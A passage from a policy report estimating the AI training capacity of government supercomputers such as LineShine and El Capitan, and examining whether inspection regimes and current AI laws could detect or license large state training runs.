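Zhou and colleagues explain that their models need 32-bit precision and an extra round of derivatives, neither of which language models normally require, so their result is a poor guide to language-model training. The satellite run is a closer comparison, and its 15 per cent is well below the 31 per cent that the Apertus team achieved on Alps. Memory may be one reason. An LX2 has only 32 gigabytes of fast memory, against 80 on a standard H100, so the software has to keep moving data in from a larger, slower store. The programmers had to redesign much of their code to handle these transfers.

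At 1.54 exaFLOP/s, LineShine would take about two years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If engineers raised utilisation to 40 per cent across the whole machine, it would take about nine months. An inspector could not assume that utilisation would stay at 15 per cent, because the machine is new and its software is still improving.

A long run would also stand out less by its size on LineShine than on many shared machines. People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) reports 22 applications that each used more than 10 million cores, or nearly three-quarters of the machine. Jobs of that size appear to be normal there, so an inspector reading the logs would have to look for a job that kept recurring for months.

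### Machines missing from the list

China first topped the TOP500 in 2010 and stopped submitting its new machines in 2023, after years of American export controls, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). Ma Jihua, a Chinese technology analyst, said in Global Times' *China's supercomputer returns to top of global ranking* (2026) that China had held back because of sanctions and caution about disclosure. Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research firm, told Reuters that China's decision to submit LineShine surprised him more than the machine's speed.

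That decision did not bring the other machines back to the list. China had 18 systems on the November list and the United States 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). TOP500 noted that nobody had reported another big Chinese system.

At least two large Chinese machines seem to be missing from the TOP500. One led the 2025 edition of China's own ranking, the TOP100. The Shenzhen centre said that LineShine was 4.5 times as fast as that machine, which implies that the older machine runs at about 0.49 exaFLOP/s. That speed would have placed it eighth on the June TOP500, where LineShine was the only Chinese system in the top ten.

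The second is in the paper by Zhou and colleagues, who ran their model on LineShine and on CNIS, another Chinese system with about 45,000 accelerators. They call both machines exascale. Their largest run on CNIS reached 1.05 exaFLOP/s, which they give as 35.5 per cent of peak, so the machine's 32-bit peak is about 2.95 exaFLOP/s. Its Linpack score cannot be worked out from that, but LineShine is the only Chinese machine among the TOP500's five exascale systems, and someone who read only the TOP500 would not learn about CNIS.

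### Could an inspector have found LineShine earlier?

TOP500 described LineShine as "previously unlisted" when it entered the ranking, but signs of it had appeared earlier. Construction of its building began in November 2022, and the centre first switched the machine on in December 2025. In January 2026 *Matrix-PIC* described LX2 processors in an "LS pilot system". Zhou and colleagues published their full-scale results in April, and China unveiled LineShine on 27 April, according to Ling (2026), in *China’s LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings*. A reader of the scientific literature could have learned of the new processor five months before TOP500 listed the machine.

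LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, more than four times the level at which satellites reliably find computing sites. It takes up only about 333 square metres, by Dongarra's figures, compared with 557 for El Capitan. A satellite image would not show what kind of chips a building held. Scientific papers supplied the missing detail about LineShine because researchers wanted credit for their results. A military centre could forbid its staff to publish, and an inspector would then know that a building had a large power supply but little about what was inside.

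Supplier records, which could help an inspector check El Capitan or a British defence machine, would also be harder to get for LineShine. Dongarra reports that the builders have not said who made the LX2 processor or by what process. Tom's Hardware cites an industry analyst who calls it a Huawei processor, but considers a joint design or another state-backed developer possible too. Without knowing the manufacturer, an inspector could not compare the number of processors made with the number installed.

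Independent researchers can help only to a limited extent. Epoch AI, which tracks Chinese clusters, publishes only anonymised, rounded data on them, partly to protect its sources. Suppose a treaty declaration listed a centre with 9,600 chips and the public data included an unnamed cluster with about 10,000. Only someone with access to the original records could tell whether they were the same machine or the second was one that China had not declared.

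China's history with foreign supervision might make its government especially reluctant to open a supercomputer to inspection. People's Daily recalls that in the 1980s imported high-performance computers had to be kept in glass rooms, with foreign staff holding the keys and vetting all the data. The newspaper calls this a long-standing motive for building Chinese supercomputers. An inspector who asked for LineShine's job logs would be seeking some of the same access to a machine that China built without foreign suppliers.

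### National centres, cities, telecom companies and private firms

LineShine is only one part of China's public compute. Ownership falls roughly into four layers, with many mixed cases:

| Layer | Usual owner | Who would probably hold the job logs |
|---|---|---|
| National supercomputing centres | A public institution or university | The centre |
| City-funded AI computing centres | A city body or its investment company, sometimes with a supplier | The local operating company or the supplier |
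| State telecom companies | China Mobile, China Telecom or China Unicom | The same company |
| Private technology companies | Firms such as Alibaba and Tencent | The same company |

The national centres are generally government-owned. Most of the city centres and the telecom companies' clusters are at least state-backed. Private companies' machines are neither government-owned nor state-backed unless public money pays for them. Epoch AI's ownership figure for China combines all four layers.

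Cities and universities have a large part in these centres, so the word "national" can be misleading. Dongarra credits LineShine to the Shenzhen centre and Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center Co. Ltd, with partners. The centre has also used the name Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, so it and the company are probably closely connected. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) credits a team led by Lu, a professor there who directs the national centres in Shenzhen and Guangzhou. The Shenzhen centre probably operates LineShine, but these accounts do not establish who legally owns the hardware. China's central government would have to sign a treaty, but permission to enter the building might also involve Shenzhen's city government.

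The telecom companies rent computing power to outsiders, so some of the usual cloud checks could work there, although one state body might still be reporting on another. City centres may be easier to check where a private supplier runs them, because the supplier has to keep accurate accounts of its own.

Sugon, a Chinese computer manufacturer, exhibited the Dawning 8000 at a trade fair in Shanghai in July 2026. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls it China's first domestically produced cluster with 100,000 accelerator cards, but the exhibit does not establish how many cards are running. Such clusters will be state-backed if cities or telecom companies buy them, but may not be if internet companies do.

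### What 2,592 exaflops means

Xie Cun, an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, put China's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, 146 per cent more than a year earlier. That implies about 1,050 exaflops in September 2025. Global Times notes that the ministry's measure differs from the 64-bit one used for TOP500 scores.

The total equals about 237 LineShines at the machine's peak speed in 16-bit operations, the unit Chinese officials usually use for intelligent computing. Dividing the total by LineShine's Linpack score, which measures 64-bit operations, would give almost 1,200, about five times as many.

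The ministry's total can't be reliably converted to H100s either. If it adds up dense 16-bit peak speeds, it equals about 2.6 million H100s working at 16 bits. If some centres instead reported the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise, the true number could be as low as half that. The total also includes chips of very different ages and designs.

The larger problem for a licence is that the total covers private companies as well as the state. Estimating the state's share from the worldwide public share in Pilz and colleagues would be a guess, because Chinese cities and telecom companies have invested so heavily. An inspector also cannot tell from a national total whether the capacity is in a few huge clusters or hundreds of small ones.

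### How much stands idle

The best-known estimates of unused capacity are from 2025. In March, MIT Technology Review cited two Chinese news outlets as reporting that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing resources were unused. In July, industry sources told Reuters that data centres were using only about 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. The two estimates roughly agree, but both come from press reporting and interviews rather than published meter readings.

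They are also out of date. By the ministry's figures, China added about 1,540 exaflops in the year to September 2026, nearly 60 per cent of the current total. Usage figures from early 2025 could not have included those chips. Demand for AI computing has since grown, so the idle share may now be much lower, though fast construction could also have created new surpluses.

MIT Technology Review found that inexperienced investors had built many of the empty centres, often in remote regions where land and electricity were cheap. Idle chips are not necessarily usable for a large training run, which needs thousands of compatible chips with fast connections between them. Ten centres with 1,000 mixed chips each would be a poor substitute for one well-connected cluster of 10,000, even if the total official capacity were the same. No one seems to have reliably estimated how much of the 2,592 exaflops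 meets that requirement.

Idle capacity in a large centre would, however, particularly worry an inspector. On Frontier, a secret run would take hours away from other research groups, who would notice. In a city computing centre that used only a quarter of its chips, the operator could give half the machine to an undeclared run without displacing any customers. China's current five-year plan calls for an integrated national computing network to coordinate these centres. If that network recorded every centre's free and occupied chips, Chinese officials would have a much better chance of noticing an unlicensed run, and a treaty body could ask to see the same records.

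## What the state machines add up to, and whether they could train a frontier model

Nobody outside China can split its national total into state and private shares, but chip counts and speeds are published for eight large public machines, including LineShine. Together they have the computing power of about 179,000 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Even so, seven of the eight could each complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year.

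### Converting the machines to one unit

Each machine's H100 equivalent is its number of chips multiplied by the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed, divided by the H100's, which Epoch AI takes as 1,979 trillion operations per second. AMD gives 1,961 trillion for El Capitan's chip and 5,033 trillion for Lux's. Frontier's older chip reaches only 383 trillion, at both 8 and 16 bits.

Aurora's chip has 128 cores that each perform 8,192 8-bit operations per clock tick (Intel, 2024), and Intel lists a top speed of 1.6 billion ticks per second. Multiplying these figures gives 1,678 trillion operations per second, or 0.85 of an H100.

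| Machine | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 63,744 | 0.85 | 54,000 |
| El Capitan | 46,080 | 0.99 | 45,700 |
| JUPITER | 23,536 | 1.00 | 23,500 |
| LineShine | 45,360 | 0.49 | 22,000 |
| Alps | 10,752 | 1.00 | 10,800 |
| Lux | about 4,030 | 2.54 | 10,200 |
| Frontier | 39,424 | 0.19 | 7,600 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 1.00 | 5,400 |
| **Total** | | | **about 179,000** |

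The legal owners of LineShine and Lux are not publicly established. Without those two the total is 147,000.

Aurora's figure is the largest and least reliable. Its 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, which Intel considers useful for running finished models but not for training them. The calculation also uses the chip's maximum clock speed, and at the base speed of 0.9 billion ticks per second Aurora would count as about 30,000. El Capitan's figure is more reliable. LLNL's *Reference Systems* gives the older count of 44,544 chips, but using it would change the total by less than 1 per cent.

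### What the total leaves out

The sum is a minimum because it omits many smaller public machines. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* lists chip counts for nine more machines with H100-generation chips, in Japan, Spain, Taiwan, Singapore, Sweden, France and the United States, which add about 20,000 H100-equivalents. Public centres also run some 26,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, each equivalent to about a third of an H100, which adds 8,000. El Capitan's three smaller siblings add between 6,000 and 7,000. South Korea's Hangang, the largest newcomer to the November TOP500, probably has about 8,000 GH200 chips, judging by how its Linpack score compares with those of JUPITER and Alps. Including all of these brings the total to around 220,000 H100-equivalents.

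Some state-backed machines are also large enough to matter. The South Korean government procured 8,160 Nvidia B200 chips, which are operated by two private companies, NHN Cloud and Kakao. The chips equal roughly 18,500 H100s, more than three times the computing power of Isambard-AI. The Italian state is the largest shareholder in the oil company Eni, whose HPC7 supercomputer entered the TOP500 in sixth place in June, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). HPC7 uses the same type of chip as El Capitan, and its Linpack score suggests that it has about 14,000 of them.

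China could change the total much more. The industry ministry's figure of 2,592 exaflops is equivalent to perhaps 2.6 million H100s. If Chinese state bodies own 7 per cent of that, they have as much compute as all eight machines in the table combined.

Classified machines are the other large unknown. A secret cluster of 40,000 Blackwell chips would add 100,000 H100-equivalents. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, the chips would cost $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion, which a big defence budget could probably cover without a visible line item. About 3.4 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's sales data have no named owner, enough to include several such clusters.

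### Why the share is so far below 15 per cent

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so perhaps 16 million were running. The six machines in the table other than Lux and LineShine were in service by then. Their combined 147,000 H100-equivalents were 0.7 per cent of the total sold, or 0.9 per cent of those running.

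Most of the gap between this and the 15 per cent public share that Pilz and colleagues found in March 2025 is due to private machines missing from their dataset. If they missed only private machines, the public share of the world's compute was 1.5 to 3 per cent.

Growth in the world's stock explains much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies about 9 million H100-equivalents at the end of March. Aurora, El Capitan, Frontier and Alps, which were running by then, made up about 1.3 per cent of it. That is close to the bottom of the range from Pilz and colleagues, who also counted smaller public machines and Chinese ones. Over the next nine months, JUPITER and Isambard-AI raised the listed machines' total by a quarter, while the world's stock more than doubled.

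The share has probably fallen again since. If the stock kept tripling each year, it was around 50 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, and the eight machines would be less than 0.4 per cent of it. A partial count by Epoch AI also suggests a small share. The 96 large sites it tracked in November had 15.8 million H100-equivalents, according to ITPro, and the eight machines equal about 1 per cent of that.

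### The largest company sites

When El Capitan first headed the TOP500 in November 2024, it had almost half the AI computing power of the largest company site. Epoch AI publishes a series of the record holders:

| Date | Largest company site | H100-equivalents | El Capitan as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 44% (on its November debut) |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 22% |
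| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 12% |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 6% |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 4% |

El Capitan barely changed in that time. The record doubled every seven months, and a state that buys one flagship machine every five or six years cannot keep up. Epoch AI thinks most of its estimates for record holders are within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, so errors in the data cannot explain a twentyfold difference.

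The comparison is similar for power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, while the five exascale machines on the TOP500 together draw 151 megawatts.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the state machines, because a company may divide a site among many customers and tasks. Epoch AI warns that the largest data centre is not necessarily the largest training cluster. El Capitan, by contrast, was designed to run single jobs across thousands of nodes. But a leading developer uses several sites. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, nearly ten times the eight state machines combined.

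### How long a training run would take

The times below are for training runs of 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025. The times assume that the run uses the whole machine, with 16-bit arithmetic and 35 per cent utilisation, which is close to what Oak Ridge's staff reached on Frontier (32 to 38 per cent) and the Apertus team reached on Alps (31 per cent).

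El Capitan has 46,080 chips, each with a peak speed of 981 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a combined peak of 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At 35 per cent of that peak, the machine performs 1.6 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, so 10²⁶ operations take about 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days.

| Machine | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 6 days | 62 days | 10 months |
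| El Capitan | 7 days | 73 days | 1 year |
| JUPITER | 14 days | 142 days | 1.9 years |
| Frontier | 22 days | 219 days | 3 years |
| LineShine | 30 days | 302 days | 4.1 years |
| Alps | 31 days | 311 days | 4.3 years |
| Lux | 33 days | 326 days | 4.5 years |
| Isambard-AI | 61 days | 1.7 years | 8.4 years |
| Colossus 2, for comparison | 7 hours | 3 days | 15 days |

Frontier ranks higher here than in the first table because its chips are as fast at 16 bits as at 8. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve the times for El Capitan, JUPITER, Alps, Lux and Isambard-AI, but not for the other three state machines.

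The HPL-MxP results suggest that 35 per cent is too high for Aurora. At that rate Aurora would run at 18.7 exaFLOP/s, far above its score of 11.6 on a benchmark that demands less of the network than training does. El Capitan would run at 15.8 exaFLOP/s, a little below its score of 16.7. If Aurora trained at its benchmark speed, 10²⁶ operations would take it about 100 days, and El Capitan would be the fastest of the eight. LineShine's time is also optimistic, because its programmers have reached only 15 per cent so far.

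El Capitan's HPL-MxP score also helps with the disagreement about its peak speed. If the 16-bit peak were 18.2 exaFLOP/s, the lower figure, which comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the machine would have reached 92 per cent of it on HPL-MxP. On Linpack it reached only 63 per cent of the 64-bit peak that the laboratory lists, so AMD's figure is probably the better one for an inspector to use. On Livermore's figure the 10²⁶ run would take six months.

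By late 2026 a run the size of Grok 4's may no longer count as a frontier run. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown four to five times a year over the long term, though it has few data on closed models after early 2025. If that trend continued from Grok 4, a frontier run would use 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. El Capitan would take six to nine years to complete such a run, and Colossus 2 would take three to four months. None of the listed state machines could train such a model while it was still at the frontier.

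### Too small for the frontier, large enough for a licence

Licence thresholds stay fixed as the frontier advances, so a machine well behind the frontier can still pass one. El Capitan has about 4 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, yet it could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in ten weeks. All the others except Isambard-AI could do so within a year in 16-bit arithmetic, and Isambard-AI could in about ten months if its users trained in 8-bit. All eight could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months or less.

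A machine needs about 9,200 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in a year at 16-bit precision and 35 per cent utilisation. Satellites begin to detect sites reliably at a slightly larger size, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 8-bit precision 4,600 H100s would be enough, and a site of that size could easily escape notice. An international agreement that exempted government machines because they are much smaller than the companies' would therefore exempt many that could carry out a training run large enough to need a licence.

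A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would probably be weaker than the best commercial models, and a regulator might reasonably raise the threshold as the frontier advances. But such a model could still be dangerous, because developers learn to get more out of the same compute, and a weapons laboratory could aim at a narrow military ability instead of general performance. A state might also prefer a somewhat weaker model that it fully controlled.

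### What would get in the way

The training times assume that one team has the whole machine, which almost never happens on an open system. On Frontier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 60 per cent of a year's hours, as large a share as the INCITE competition distributes to all its projects. On JUPITER, it would use nearly four-fifths of the EU's half of the year's hours. On El Capitan, the NNSA could decide on such a run internally, but it would displace about a fifth of the year's weapons work.

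Software is less of an obstacle than it was. Oak Ridge's staff had to rebuild several tools in 2023 to train on AMD's chips, but AMD now sells the same family of chips to AI companies, so it has a reason to maintain those tools. Efficiency at full scale remains a problem. The University of Maryland-led run reached only 22 per cent of peak on about two-fifths of Frontier, and at that efficiency the 10²⁶ run would take 348 days instead of 219.

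The final training run is also only part of the work. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. A state project that followed the same pattern would need at least twice the compute of the final run, so a 10²⁶ model would occupy El Capitan for five months or more. A state does have the advantage of fewer users to serve. OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 to serve its customers, but a government that wanted a model for a few thousand officials could use nearly all of its machine for training.

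The main constraint may be a shortage of experienced staff. The largest documented language-model training run on the public machines described here is Apertus, which used 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifteenth of 10²⁶. Its team and those at the national laboratories know how to run a model across thousands of chips, but hardly anyone outside the leading companies has trained one at the scale of Grok 4. A government could hire people who have, or it could partner with a company, as Los Alamos did to run OpenAI's model on Venado.

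A shortage of data would probably not prevent a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens for each parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, 10²⁶ FLOP would then train a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The Apertus team assembled 15 trillion tokens from public sources. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion by the same rule, so a state might have to license text or use its own records. The Genesis Mission already plans to train models on federal data.

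### Taking over private compute

A government that needed more compute quickly could turn to the companies on its territory. The five largest American owners of AI chips held about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, some of them abroad. That is about 120 times the combined total of Aurora, El Capitan, Frontier and Lux.

In the United States the most likely legal basis is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders that are necessary for national defence and fill them before any others. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The company would keep its hardware and be paid for the work. The power to set priorities does not cover employment contracts, so the government could claim time on a cluster but could not compel the engineers who know how to use it.

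Outright seizure would be harder. The act's requisition power lapsed in 1953, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a law allowing the seizure of AI clusters, but the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes further in one respect, because it lets ministers make regulations in a serious emergency to requisition property, with or without compensation. But the regulations expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and they lapse sooner if Parliament does not approve them. The cloud companies Nebius and Nscale have announced 14,000 Blackwell chips for Britain, equal to about 35,000 H100s. These could perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so ministers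 would have to renew the regulations repeatedly to complete a run of 10²⁶.

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 obliges organisations and individuals to accept the requisition of civilian resources once the state orders a mobilisation. Alibaba's centre at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, has a capacity of about 130,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's data on large sites, which is six times that of LineShine. If the state requisitioned the centre, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run there in under a month, provided the chips trained as well as H100s.

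No government appears to have used such powers to train a model, and it is unclear how courts would apply them. A government might not need them, because it can rent compute instead. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. That is far more than any public supercomputer in the table cost, but a large state could afford it if it considered the model a matter of security.

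A priority order would change who uses a machine but not who owns it, so a treaty register of government-owned machines would not show the order. The company would still have job logs and billing records, but the government might forbid it to share them. Displaced customers would notice the lost capacity, as researchers would on Frontier, though they might not learn the reason. A treaty could require states to report any order that claimed more than a set amount of private compute.

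### How planned machines would change the sum

| Planned machines | H100-equivalents | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Solstice and Equinox, Argonne | 275,000 | Undecided |
| Five European machines and upgrades | 30,000 | Mostly EuroHPC and host states |
| UK AI Research Resource, 2030 target | up to 109,000 | Some of it rented |
| EU gigafactories at full size | about 1.4 million | Probably private consortia |
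| Stargate UAE, January 2028 | 2 million | G42 is building it; owner of the chips unclear |

The gigafactory figure assumes seven sites at their minimum phase-two size, with each chip equivalent to 2.5 H100s. The five European projects are in Italy, Spain, Germany and Sweden, and the largest is a machine in Bologna with more than 8,000 Nvidia chips. The Stargate UAE figure is a projection by Epoch AI, which also projects that 250,000 H100-equivalents will be running there in December 2026.

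If the government ends up owning Solstice and Equinox, those two and the five European projects would raise the total from 179,000 to about 480,000 H100-equivalents. Solstice alone could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about ten weeks. Solstice would still be small beside company sites of the same period, since Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. If the world's stock only doubled each year from the end of 2025, 480,000 would be 0.6 per cent of it by the end of 2027.

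The state-backed projects could add about seven times as much as that government-owned total. A very rough entry in Epoch AI's dataset, based on the planned power supply, puts the complete Abu Dhabi campus at 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, as many as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The war has already changed the plans for that campus, and it may never reach that size. If it did, a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser would hold a larger site than any Epoch AI projects for an American company before 2028.

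## Which existing AI rules reach government machines

Seven of the eight public machines could perform 10²⁶ operations within a year. That number of operations is the threshold in three American state laws and ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. These laws place their main duties on whoever develops a model, not on whoever owns or operates the machine. None requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before training, so none creates a training licence. Most of their duties would probably not apply to a government that trained a large model on its own machine for its own use.

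### The EU's AI Act

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

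Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, any "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model and places it on the EU market counts as a provider. That means supplying the model for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A ministry that trained a model and kept it for its own officials would not normally meet that condition. If it used the model to decide benefit claims, the act's separate rules on high-risk systems could cover that use, but not the training run.

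Article 2 also contains three exclusions that matter here:

- The act does not affect member states' powers over national security, and it does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It makes no difference whether a ministry or a company does the work.
- It does not apply to models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research.
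- It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

The word "exclusively" limits the first exclusion. According to the act's preamble, a system with both a military and a civilian purpose is covered. If the German defence ministry trained a model on JUPITER and later gave it to the tax office, the tax office's system could fall under the act. But the Commission might not learn of the model until the tax office received it, long after the training run.

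A public laboratory that releases its model is more likely to be covered. If Jülich trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and published it for companies to use, it could hardly claim that the model was solely for research. It could still argue that a free release by a public institute is not a commercial activity, and whether that argument succeeded might depend on how it supplied the model.

If Jülich did count as a provider, the Commission could enforce the rules against it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The articles that give these powers make no exception for public bodies. A separate provision lets each member state decide how far its own public authorities can be fined, but it covers only penalties that national authorities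 impose. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models cover documents and models, but do not include a right to search a computing centre for an undeclared training run.

### The three American state laws

Three state laws regulate developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train: the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the three sets of thresholds as "materially identical". The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

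The laws differ in ways that matter for a public machine:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Filing from 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Who can be a developer | A "person", not defined in the act | Individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies | Individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies |
| Exemption for universities | None | Academic research at accredited institutions in the state | None |
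| Must a large developer file a statement with the state? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the date California's law takes effect, and another law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, gives the date for New York's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has neither New York's exemption for universities nor its restriction to models with some connection to the state.

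The filing rules in New York and Illinois come closest to a training licence. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a covered model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the developer's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about the planned training run. The rules therefore create a register of companies, and the state does not decide whether a particular model may go ahead.

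The New York and Illinois laws do not cover government agencies because both define a "person" as a nongovernmental body. California's position is less certain. The state's courts do not always read "person" to include public bodies. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act.

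California's SB 53 also provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cloud to be set up within the University of California if possible. The plan depends on money from a future budget. If the university used CalCompute to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a court might have to decide whether the university was a "person" under SB 53.

### Could Illinois regulate Aurora's operator?

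The exclusion of government agencies does not automatically extend to the contractors that run the US national laboratories. UChicago Argonne, LLC operates Aurora, which is in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly included limited liability companies in its definition of a person, so the contractor could count as a developer even though the Energy Department could not.

Suppose the department told Argonne to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP on Aurora in 2028. The contractor would arguably be the one that "trains, or initiates the training of" the model. It would count as a large developer because its owner, the University of Chicago, has yearly revenue of several billion dollars. On a literal reading, the contractor would have to file a disclosure statement and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would be entitled to see any materials the audit reasonably required,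 but the contractor could insist that the auditor read them on site and take few notes.

All three state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion could leave the contractor with little to assess, but does not remove the contractor from the definition of a developer.

The US Constitution would be a larger obstacle for Illinois. Federal law takes priority over state law, and the Supreme Court has long prevented states from regulating the federal government's own operations. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), it ruled that Maryland could not punish a postal employee for driving a government truck without a state licence. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), it ruled that a contractor did not need an Arkansas licence to build on an Air Force base, because the federal government had already judged the contractor fit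 for the work.

A duty to file a statement before developing a model resembles those licences, so the contractor would have a good argument against it. A court might be more likely to uphold a duty to report an accident. Under *United States v. Washington* (2022), a case about sick workers at the Energy Department's Hanford nuclear site, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or treat its contractors worse than others. A law that treats all developers alike therefore has a better chance of being upheld. No court appears to have tested any of the three AI laws on this point.

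California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer, or where federal law overrides it. OpenAI has a model on the classified Venado machine at Los Alamos. If its contract forbade the company to disclose an incident there, SB 53's 15-day reporting duty would not apply.

Companies that train on public machines have no general exemption. If a large developer bought time on AMD's half of Lux, it would have to file the same reports with California as if it had used its own chips. The laws add the compute used for fine-tuning and other later changes to that of the original run, so a company could not stay below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by doing half the work on Lux and half elsewhere. The rule is less clear if a national laboratory did the second half, because the laws refer to changes that "the developer" makes.

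There is no equivalent federal duty to report such runs. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-state human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify.

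Unlike the American state laws, the convention is mainly about governments. Article 3 applies it to AI activities "undertaken by public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". This would cover both a ministry and a contractor such as UChicago Argonne. Parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life, and report to one another on how they have done so.

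The same article then exempts most of the training runs an inspector would want to check. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.

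A training run on El Capitan for the nuclear weapons programme would therefore be exempt as defence work. A training run on Isambard-AI for the health service would probably be exempt as development until the model was ready, after which the convention would apply. The convention has no compute threshold and gives nobody the right to inspect a machine, so even a fully covered run would not need a licence.

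### Immunity from other states' laws

State immunity partly explains these gaps. International law treats states as equals, so the courts of one state generally cannot judge the sovereign acts of another. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by hearing claims over crimes German forces committed in the Second World War, and that the seriousness of the crimes did not remove that immunity.

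Most countries now make an exception to state immunity for commercial acts. The main statutes are the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 and Britain's State Immunity Act of 1978. If a state company such as HUMAIN sold chip-hours to an American start-up and failed to deliver, the start-up could probably sue it in an American court. A defence ministry that trained an intelligence model on its own chips would have a much stronger claim to immunity. Even where a court can hear a case, separate rules usually protect property that a state uses for public purposes, so a creditor or foreign regulator could not simply have a research supercomputer seized.

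The EU's AI Act excludes national security because the EU's founding treaty leaves it as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Immunity does not explain the gaps in the Act, because member states have accepted EU law and the Commission can take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

### Why governments rarely license themselves

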